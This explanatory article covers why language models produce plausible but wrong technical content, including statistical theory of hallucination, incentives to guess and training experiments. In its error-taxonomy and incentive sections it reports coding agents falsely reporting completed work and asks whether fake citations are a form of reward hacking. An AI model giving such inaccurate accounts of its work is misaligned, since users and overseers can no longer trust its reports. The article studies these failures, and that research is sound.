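# Why large language models write plausible but wrong technical content

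## The error and how language models write text

Large language models are computer programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. They produce explanations, summaries and working software, but also text and code that read like the work of a competent person and name a function, package, paper or result that does not exist. Researchers call this hallucination. The clearest cases are in programming, because anyone can look up a function or run the code.

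Suppose a user wants to load a file in the JSON Lines format, where each line holds one record in the JSON notation, into pandas, a Python library for working with tables. A model may answer with this line:

```
pandas.read_jsonl("data.jsonl")
```

The function does not exist, so Python stops with an error when it reaches the call. The correct call is `pandas.read_json("data.jsonl", lines=True)`. According to the pandas documentation, the `lines` setting makes `read_json` read one JSON object per line and is off by default. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of hallucination in multi-turn conversations, gives the wrong call as a standard example of the error.

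The mistake is easy to make. The functions listed in pandas' *Input/output* include `read_csv`, `read_excel` and `read_json`, each named `read_` followed by the format. A programmer who had never opened the documentation might well see a file name ending in `.jsonl` and guess `read_jsonl`. Guessing this way would have worked for the other three formats, but pandas handles JSON Lines with an extra argument instead of a separate function, which the programmer couldn't infer from the pattern.

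### From a prompt to a line of code

In the technical sense, a language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook of the field, use the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If the program picks "all", it adds the word to the text and runs the model again, which now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The two-word continuation "all the" therefore has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In general, for a prompt *c* and a continuation of *n* tokens:

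$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i \mid c,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

This number measures how well a continuation fits the text before it. It is not the probability that the continuation is true, although the two are often correlated.

A chatbot produces its answer through the same loop. The software joins the user's question to the developer's standing instructions, splits the result into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network processes these lists and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the answer.

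*Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2024) describes the common ways to pick a token. The model can always take the most probable one (greedy sampling) or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after discarding the unlikely candidates. Random draws don't fully explain invented names. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models still invented package names under greedy sampling. In those cases, the model gave each token of the wrong name a higher probability than any alternative.

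Something similar plausibly happens with the pandas call. Tokenizers split names differently, but at some point the text reads `pandas.read_json` and the next token is either an opening bracket or one more letter. The `.jsonl` in the file name makes the letter more likely. Every token after that letter depends on it, so an explanation below the code will probably describe `read_jsonl` as if it were real. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) report a more extreme example in *Refusing the Impossible*. They asked DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model, for help with a JavaScript package whose name they had made up. The reply contained an installation command, a table of options and a security tip.

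### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, which are set during training. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text, most of it from the web. At each position the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Jurafsky and Martin cite a model with 405 billion parameters and more than 15 trillion tokens of training text. The model also picks up a good deal of knowledge in the process, since having stored who wrote *A Room of One's Own* helps it predict the end of a sentence about the book's author.

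But the text carries no labels for true and false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. The model sees only examples of fluent language. Spelling and matching brackets follow rules that recur throughout the text, so large models rarely get them wrong, but a stranger's birthday follows no rule. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) bases a mathematical account of hallucination on this contrast. The pandas call lies somewhere between the two cases. Its correct form is public and well documented, but a strong regularity favors the wrong one.

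A model fresh from pretraining continues text and need not answer anything. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model replied with another request of the same sort, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages:

- In instruction tuning, the model learns to predict good responses to many kinds of request.
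- In preference alignment, people or other models compare two responses, and the algorithm makes the preferred one more probable.
- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and the algorithm reinforces the correct attempts.

A preference is a weaker signal of accuracy than a fact check. In one public preference dataset, a user asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The response marked as better begins with an admission of ignorance, followed by the claim that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies".

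Verifiable rewards are based on checking the model's output against facts, but this happens only during training. When the finished model writes `read_jsonl`, no part of the loop looks the name up. Current models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which can catch a mistake, but the same network generates that reasoning from the same stored knowledge.

An agent is a language model that can call other programs, or tools. It writes a search query or a command, the surrounding software executes it, and the model reads the result as text. An agent that runs the pandas line gets an error message, which makes a correction far more likely. But the model still has to issue the call and then write something that agrees with the result, and it does both by predicting tokens.

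### Four terms

A hallucination is a plausible statement or piece of code, presented as fact, that is false or refers to something that does not exist. Some researchers define the word by support instead of truth. Fan and colleagues call an output hallucinated when neither the model's stored knowledge nor the documents it was given support it, so a true claim with a useless citation can count as a hallucination.

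Grounding is the link between a statement and something that can confirm it, such as a document, the result of running code, or a package registry. A package registry is a public list of installable code packages, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Linguists use "grounding" differently, for the signals people give in conversation to show that they have understood each other.

Abstaining means answering "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One answered with a term from mathematics and another with an investment fund. All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for context.

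A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to answers match how often those answers are right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% will be correct. A calibrated model can still state falsehoods. If a model assigns a probability of 1/365 to every possible birthday of a stranger, it is well calibrated, but any date it names will almost certainly be wrong. Calibrated probabilities are useful because they show when the model should abstain.

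### Five errors that are easy to confuse

The pandas call uses an invented name. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) gives another example, `np.linear_regression`, a function that the numerical library NumPy does not have. A model can also invent an argument for a real function. Fan and colleagues mention a call to Python's `json.loads` with the argument `ignore_comments`, which the function does not accept.

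A model trained on older code can learn facts that were once correct but are now outdated. For example, programmers used to pass a string of JSON text straight to `pandas.read_json`, but the maintainers deprecated this in version 2.1.0, meaning that they advise against it and may remove it. A model can also invent a name while replacing an outdated one. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a case in which a model had to replace a deprecated Android call, `setAudioStreamType`, with its successor. The model used the right successor but passed it a constant, `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, that appears nowhere in the library.

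In a wrong inference, a step of the reasoning fails, though every name may be real and current. Dasu and colleagues distinguish wrong inferences from hallucinations by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it refers to. If a sorting routine has a wrong boundary, the debugger can correct the boundary and keep the algorithm, which exists, so the error is a wrong inference. Importing a nonexistent module is a hallucination because someone has to replace the import itself.

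A model can also write code that runs but misdescribe what it does in a comment, a function name or the surrounding explanation. One request from Dasu and colleagues was for an exact count of the distinct items in a stream of data, using a fixed amount of memory however many there are. No program can do this. A model could still reply with code that counts correctly but uses more and more memory, and add a comment saying that memory use is fixed. Of the hallucinations Dasu and colleagues collected, 43% would compile and run and were false only in their comments or explanation. Ordinary software tests miss these errors because they check only how the code runs.

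A false report of work done is a false claim about the model's own actions. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Other cases are harder to classify. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changed a program's database setup and announced that the missing tables would now exist. The agent did make the edit, but the new routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment, and the user got the same errors after a restart. The agent's false report of success was based on a wrong account of the code.

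Researchers define "hallucination" differently. Fan and colleagues exclude reasoning errors, such as 1+1=3, and errors caused by outdated training data. Miranda-Pena and colleagues exclude syntax errors but include passing the wrong type of data to a real function, and they note that other authors treat code errors in general as hallucinations. Narrow definitions make sense for measuring one ability at a time, but an explanation of why fluent technical text goes wrong has to cover both invented facts and failed reasoning, partly because a reader often cannot tell which has occurred. When a model states the wrong output for a program, for example, the cause may be a false fact about what a function returns or a mistake in tracing a loop.

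### What a rate counts

Studies use different denominators to calculate hallucination rates, so the same model can have different rates. Suppose that 2% of the package names a model writes are invented, and that each response mentions five packages. If the errors are independent, about 10% of responses contain at least one invented name.

Fan and colleagues use two denominators within one benchmark. For law, medicine and research questions, they divide the number of hallucinated claims by the number of claims they could check. For code, they divide the number of responses with any hallucination by the total number of responses, because a function that looks nonexistent in isolation may be defined a few lines earlier. Both choices are reasonable, but the benchmark's overall average mixes a rate per claim with a rate per response. Yang and colleagues calculate a rate per report. They found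 at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports by coding agents, or 37%. The share of individual claims that were false could be much lower.

Models can also decline to answer, which complicates things further. OpenAI published results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns below are calculated from the others by division.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions attempted | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
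|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 76% | 99% |

The gap between the models is 49 percentage points on the first measure of error, about 22 on the second and about 65 on the third. The third measure counts only the questions a model did not answer correctly. On those questions, o4-mini almost always gave a wrong answer, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained two times out of three. The second measure is more informative than the third for a user deciding how far to trust an answer the model has given.

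### Kinds of evidence

Statistical theory can prove that the way models learn must cause certain errors, if a model meets the theory's assumptions. Training experiments can isolate a cause because researchers control which facts a model sees and how often, but the models are usually small and the facts artificial. Studies of a trained model's internals can find signals that accompany a guess and test the effect of changing them, though typically in only a few models.

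Specially written prompts are a good way to separate grounding from correctness, because a failure on an ordinary programming task may be either a bug or a fabrication. Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests that nobody could satisfy, so that any attempted solution was ungrounded, and added 91 solvable ones to detect models that refuse everything. The 17 open-weight models they tested hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests. This is weak evidence of how often models hallucinate in everyday programming, where most requests have an answer.

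Benchmarks repeated across releases show how models have changed but rarely why, since developers alter many things between releases. Interventions, such as giving a model the documentation or a way to run its code, show what reduces the errors. Observing real use comes closest to what users experience, but it depends on someone noticing the problem. Yang and colleagues built their catalogue of false reports from conversations in which a user objected and the agent then admitted the error. Because this method misses false reports that nobody questioned, they estimated how common false reports are by checking a separate random sample against the agents' logs.

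## Statistical explanations of why models guess

A language model trained only on true statements can still produce false ones. Kalai and colleagues proved this for pretrained models, under stated assumptions, in a paper released as a preprint in September 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026. They also argue that models still guess after post-training because developers judge them by tests that give no credit for "I don't know". This argument depends on how companies build their models, which is harder to establish. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

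### The "is it valid?" problem

The theorem links writing a valid text to judging whether a given text is valid. Judging is easier, because a model that writes almost only true statements must give them more probability than false ones, and anyone who can read its probabilities can use them to sort true from false. If the training text gives no basis for sorting, a model fitted to that text will also write false statements.

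Kalai and colleagues formalize this with a finite set of plausible texts, excluding gibberish, which they split into valid texts *V* and errors *E*. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text follows a probability distribution *p* that assigns errors zero probability. The pretrained model is a second distribution, *p̂*, over the same texts.

The judging test draws half its items from *p* and the other half evenly from *E*. The model "takes" the test through a simple rule: if it gives a text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, the text counts as labeled valid, and otherwise as labeled invalid. Theorem 1 then reads:

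$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\times\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

- err is the model's error rate when it writes, meaning the total probability it gives to texts in *E*.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of test items that the rule labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is usually small, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
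- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. δ is the gap between how often the model writes one of them and how often they occur in the training distribution.

To see how the terms work, suppose a model is asked for a stranger's birthday. The plausible answers are the 365 dates and "I don't know", and the training distribution always gives the correct date. The 364 wrong dates are errors, and the correct date and "I don't know" are valid, so |*V*|/|*E*| is 2/364, or about 0.005. The results for three possible models are as follows.

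| Model | Misclassification rate | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over all dates | 0.5 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Has memorized the correct date | 0 | 0 | below 0 | 0 |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | below 0 | 0 |

A model that always abstains makes no errors, but it has the largest possible δ because its answer never appears in the training text. A model that lacks the fact can avoid errors only by abstaining.

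The proof treats the two kinds of labeling mistake separately. One is a false text labeled valid. Each such text has a weight of only 1/(2|*E*|) on the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of generating errors as to its error rate on the test. The other is a true text labeled invalid because the model gives it too low a probability. If δ is small, the model puts about as much total probability on low-probability texts as the training distribution does. Valid texts can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that total, since each gets no more than 1/|*E*|, and the rest goes to errors.

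δ should be small in a well-trained model. Suppose every probability above the threshold is multiplied by the same factor, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to total 1. The slope of the training loss with respect to that factor, measured where the factor is 1, has exactly the size δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in the factor would improve the model's predictions, and good training should already have made that change. OpenAI's preprint also includes a previously published measurement of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated and reinforcement learning made it less so. This is supporting evidence at best, because choosing among four letters is very different from writing free text.

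The theorem applies to any model that fits a probability distribution to text. It doesn't depend on the transformer network design used in current models or on generating text one token at a time.

### Facts that appear once

Theorem 1 does not give the misclassification rate, but the training data provides an estimate of it for arbitrary facts. A fact is arbitrary if nothing else in the text helps to predict it. Formally, each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a list and independently of all other answers. Birthdays approximately fit this definition.

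If the training text never answers a question of this kind, the model's output cannot depend on the correct answer. The result is the same as if someone picked the answer at random after training had finished. Any labels derived from the model's probabilities will therefore be wrong half the time on average, no better than a coin toss.

A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 can be used to estimate how often a model will face a question that its training text never answered. Suppose a biologist catches 100 butterflies, and 12 of them belong to species that appear only once in the catch. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 12%, because when each butterfly is compared with the other 99, 12 of the 100 belong to a species not found among the others.

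For a language model, the corresponding number is the singleton rate, sr: the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number *N* of training statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

where |*E_c*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, or 364 for a birthday. If 2,000 of 10,000 birthday statements give a birthday that appears nowhere else, the singleton rate is 20%, and a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Questions about famous people count for more in this average, because they come up more often.

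With 10,000 statements, the 20% is only a rule of thumb, because the third term is 0.90, which makes the bound negative, so it guarantees no minimum error rate. With 100 million statements and the same singleton rate, the term is about 0.015 and the guaranteed minimum is roughly 18%, provided δ is zero.

The theorem is consistent with a model that gets every singleton fact right. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues construct a perfectly calibrated model that remembers every fact it has seen even once. When it has not seen the answer to a question, it abstains as often as abstentions appear in the training text and otherwise guesses at random. Its error rate is about equal to the singleton rate, so no proof could establish a much higher minimum under the same assumptions. All its errors concern facts it never saw, and the singletons only indicate how many such facts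 there are. Real networks also forget some facts they have seen once, which adds errors that the theorem does not count. Follow-up experiments largely support the predicted link between singletons, calibration and errors.

The result extends a theorem from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) by Kalai and Vempala. The theorem covers a model that writes documents without a prompt, where each document contains at most one fact and none contains "I don't know". One example is a post about someone who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that writes whole posts with the same probabilities will mostly describe lunches that never took place. If half of all such posts appear only once, Kalai and Vempala expect a calibrated model to make up about half of the ones it writes.

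Both versions assume error-free training text. The later one also assumes that users ask the same kinds of question that the text contains, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Relaxing these assumptions would probably raise the error rate. Relaxing the assumption of calibration can lower it, because post-training can remove the errors by breaking calibration.

The 2023 framework also uses "fact" in a narrow sense. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up, notes that a statement counts as a fact simply because the distribution of documents includes it. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something that Wikipedia does not contain, even if the statement were true.

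### When the model fits the concept badly

A model can also fail when the training text contains everything it needs. OpenAI gives the example of asking chatbots how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", where the correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and two other chatbots gave answers as high as 6 and 7. The training text covers spelling, but the model receives the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, gets such questions right by first spelling the word out letter by letter.

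In the theory, misclassification can also come from the type of model. If even the best model of a given type mislabels a share "opt" of the items on the judging test, opt can replace errᵢᵢᵥ in the theorem, and no amount of data will bring the errors below the resulting bound. Old trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are a clear example. They have to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the models can't distinguish them and are wrong half the time.

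The theory has trouble explaining fake references to books and articles. Publications tend to be mentioned in many places, such as personal web pages, library indexes and other papers, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala concluded in 2023 that there was no statistical reason for pretraining to produce fake references, yet these are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles poorly compared with a database. That may well be right, but they do not measure how poorly, so the theory can explain fake references only after the fact and does not predict them.

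### Are function names arbitrary facts?

Function names only partly fit the definition of an arbitrary fact, which requires each answer to be independent of the others. The names of the `read_` functions in pandas, for example, are not independent. The main functions of a popular library also appear in many programs and tutorials, so their singleton rate must be close to zero. The singleton theorem therefore predicts no errors for them, as with the capitals of countries, and cannot explain why a model would write `pandas.read_jsonl`.

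Theorem 1 still applies, because it does not require facts to be arbitrary. If a pretrained model gives `read_jsonl` a high probability, that counts as a mistake on the judging test. But this comes close to restating the problem, because the theorem links writing the wrong name to failing to recognize it as wrong and does not explain why a model would fail to recognize it when the correct call is in the documentation.

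The singleton argument is stronger for obscure libraries and for functions added shortly before the training cutoff. Even there, regular naming reduces errors. Suppose a model has never seen 100 of a library's functions, but the library's naming style is regular enough to predict 80 of their names. A model that follows the style will get 20 names wrong, whereas it would get nearly all of 100 unseen birthdays wrong. The remaining errors are harder to spot, however, because they all look like names the library's developers would have chosen.

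The 2023 theorem requires that no unseen fact be far more probable than the average unseen fact, and its guarantee weakens as the ratio between the two probabilities grows. A strong naming pattern raises this ratio by making a few candidates much more probable than the rest. Package names are probably closer to the arbitrary case, since a plausible name exists on a registry only if someone happened to register it.

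### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could in principle solve the problem, since the bound does not apply to a model that abstains whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages abstaining.

Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer. Under accuracy scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, so a guess is worth 0.6 points on average and abstaining is worth nothing. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the guess is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and abstaining is better. In general, with a probability *q* of being right and a penalty *L*, guessing pays only if

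$$q-(1-q)L>0,\quad\text{or}\quad q>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty for an error | Guess only if more confident than | Average score of a guess at 60% confidence | Better choice at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | guess |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | guess |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | abstain |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. One of them is SWE-bench, in which models try to fix real software problems and tests check their fixes. A broken fix and an admission of uncertainty both score zero. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful answer may get 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

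They propose adding penalties for errors to existing benchmarks and stating those penalties in each question. They call a question "open rubric" if the model can see how errors and abstentions are scored, and "closed rubric" if it cannot. They think a separate hallucination test would not be enough because benchmarks that reward guessing would outnumber it.

This argument is weakest where it links benchmark scores to a model's behavior. Under the proposed explanation, developers keep the data, methods and versions that score well, and over time this favors models that guess. The effect would be indirect, since developers do not usually train models on the benchmarks, and OpenAI writes in its own summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The explanation is plausible, but the paper does not measure this effect.

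### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule affects how good a fix for hallucination looks. They used the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA and four leading models of the time, each with default settings. In their deliberately simple fix, the model answers a question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains.

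The table shows the average score per question before and after the fix. A penalty of 0 is plain accuracy.

| Model | Rubric unstated, penalty 0 | Rubric unstated, penalty 1 | Rubric stated, penalty 0 | Rubric stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
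| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers when the rubric is unstated. For GPT-5, the fix cut wrong answers from about 44% of all questions to 14%, but it also lowered accuracy by 7 points. Most users would accept that trade, but it would lower the model's score on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

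With a stated rubric, the fix improved every score, including those at penalties of 3 and 9. The gain at penalty 0 did not come from better decisions about when to abstain. Abstaining is pointless at that penalty, so the researchers switched to a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. They argue that knowing the rules lets a model choose the right procedure, which it could not do otherwise.

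Stating the penalty also helped without the fix, raising Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 at a penalty of 1. But all four models remained overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, their scores without the fix were negative, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

Kalai and colleagues also repeated OpenAI's comparison of two smaller models. They found the same pattern, though accuracy was somewhat lower than in OpenAI's earlier figures.

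| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | errors cost nothing, so guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | errors cost nothing, so guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models are told that wrong answers carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate than the other, so its lower accuracy without instructions came from declining to answer rather than from having less knowledge.

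The same figures show that GPT-5-mini mostly abstained when it should have. When it decided for itself whether to answer, about 43% of its answers were right. The instruction to guess made it answer another 61.7% of the questions but raised accuracy by only 5.8 percentage points. Assuming its other answers stayed about the same, only around 9% of these extra guesses were right.

### Objections to the incentive account

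*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) makes the most sweeping criticism of the incentive explanation. It argues that hallucination follows from the transformer's design and that incentives affect only the style of hallucinations. On this view, a transformer has to produce some continuation, so it never really chooses between answering and abstaining, and its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text and carry no information about what it knows. As evidence, the paper cites its "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each claim against a structured database and blocks any that fail. The paper reports that no false answers got through with this check in place.

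The first part of the argument proves little, because "I don't know" is also a continuation. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce it, but object that the model has no basis for deciding when to do so. The SimpleQA figures count against this objection, since GPT-5-mini's abstentions closely tracked its errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites contrary evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions and can assess their own answers. The oracle shows that an external check is enough to stop false answers on questions the database covers, but not that such a check is the only way to reduce them.

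No scoring rule can supply a missing fact. A model that abstains more often may invent fewer answers about a function it has never seen, but the programmer still does not have the function. The theorem from Kalai and colleagues is consistent with this, because it attributes the original errors to missing information and poor fit. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines the two accounts. It argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, and that scoring that rewards guesses amplifies it.

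In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, the academic Wei Xing accepts the mathematics but objects to the remedy on practical grounds, warning that a 75% confidence threshold would make chatbots worse to use. Xing argues that consumers want a confident answer to any question and that estimating a model's certainty takes extra computing power. If so, companies would have reason to ship models that guess even if every benchmark changed its scoring. The fix in the SimpleQA experiment does take extra computing power, since it needs two answers and a comparison for every question. But GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the questions without any such procedure, and OpenAI still released it.

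The incentive account also needs a test that separates it from plain ignorance. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to provide one using 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some asked for well-known sources, some for real but obscure ones, and some for sources that do not exist. Naboulsi compared openly available pretrained models with their own post-trained versions. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Explicitly asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not, overall, in the pretrained ones.

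This appears to support the incentive account strongly, though Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". Before collecting any data, Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where the temptation to fabricate was greatest, but it did not. A simpler explanation also fits. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, and a model that tries to supply citations it does not know will invent them. Settling the matter would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether fabrication changes with it.

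The study also found that fake citations became common in these models only after post-training, which complicates the account that errors begin in pretraining and persist afterward. Both can be true, because Theorem 1 applies to what a pretrained model writes when its prompts resemble its training data, and a direct request for references may not.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

A separate line of theory claims that all language models must hallucinate. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat the truth as a function that gives the correct output for every input, and count any mismatch between a model and this function as a hallucination. They show that no language model can learn every function that a computer can compute. A model used as a general problem solver will therefore be wrong on some inputs.

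Proofs of this type rest on a diagonal argument. They list all possible models and all possible inputs, then define a truth that differs from the first model's output on the first input, from the second model's output on the second input, and so on. Every model in the list is therefore wrong at least once. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from this that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucination instead of eliminating it, and adds that a model cannot eliminate it without outside help.

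OpenAI replies that a model without hallucinations is easy to build. It could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and respond "I don't know" to everything else. This does not contradict the theorem, which counts any mismatch with the correct output as a hallucination, including "I don't know". OpenAI uses the word in its usual sense, which covers only false claims, so a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Abstaining makes the model less useful, however, and one limited to a fixed list of questions would be of little help with programming.

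Suzuki, He and Tian (2025) point out in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that the theorems guarantee errors on infinitely many inputs, but those inputs can still be extremely rare. For example, a model that failed on every question longer than a billion characters would fail on infinitely many questions, but no user would notice. They prove that the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily small with enough training data of sufficient quality, and conclude that the computability theorems cannot explain the errors people see in practice.

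This reply doesn't refute the singleton result, which concerns cases where the data is insufficient. The singleton result is also the more useful of the two theories for predicting where errors will occur, because it relates their frequency to something one can count in the training text.

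## Training experiments on how models learn facts

Early evidence that language models fail on rare facts was correlational. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that models answer a question more accurately when more of their training documents mention the person or thing it asks about. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues extended this work to fake references. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of publications to niches with fewer than 50, and used a program to check each reference against scholarly databases.

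Their main analysis covers 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The accuracy of the references roughly follows

$$\text{quality}=\sigma(\alpha\log_{10}P+\beta\log_{10}S+\gamma)$$

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. These two quantities explain 60% of the variation in accuracy, and 74–94% within a single family of models. The formula therefore gives some idea of where models will invent references, which the singleton theorem could not do.

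But *S* measures several things. A topic with more publications has more papers to cite, and its best-known papers probably appear in more places and in more wordings. To separate these effects, researchers have to write the training text themselves.

### Invented people

The usual design comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023). They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A program picked nearly all of these at random and inserted them into sentence templates, about 50 for each attribute, to produce biographies with openings such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." The model cannot have read the facts anywhere else, and it has almost no way to infer them.

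Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on the biographies, starting with one of 124 million parameters. They then fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, on a smaller set of questions and answers about half the people, and tested it on questions about the other half. The model had been trained on these people's biographies but not on questions about them, so it had to rely on what it had learned from the biographies.

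### Storing a fact and being able to use it

When each person had only one biography, the model memorized the text almost perfectly. Given a biography up to the point where an attribute begins, it predicted the attribute's first token more than 99% of the time. After fine-tuning, however, it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did better on birth dates, at 33%, probably because the date always came right after the name. A model with 682 million parameters also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the text.

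Varying the text made a large difference, though the facts stayed the same.

| What the model read about each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from the network's internal numbers. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the text reached the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned that someone with this birth date, university and major works at Meta, rather than that Anya Forger works at Meta. A question that gives only her name leaves out those other details. In the model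 trained on five varied biographies per person, probes could predict all six attributes almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared.

Including questions and answers in pretraining also raised accuracy, to 86.6% with a single biography per person. But questions made up 80% of the entries in that training set. By comparison, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange supplied 2% of the training tokens for Llama, a family of open models.

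These results show that counting how often a fact appears is not enough to predict whether a model can use it. The singleton theorem assumes that each fact has only one wording, so it treats 500 copies of a sentence the same as 500 different sentences stating the same fact. The difference could matter for software, where many websites may copy the same automatically generated reference page for a function. A model trained on those copies might recite the page but be unable to write the call when a user describes the task. Allen-Zhu and Li did not test this, but *FictionalQA* (2025) reports a related result for invented events. Models improved least at answering questions when they trained on structured lists of the facts, and they memorized more from varied documents.

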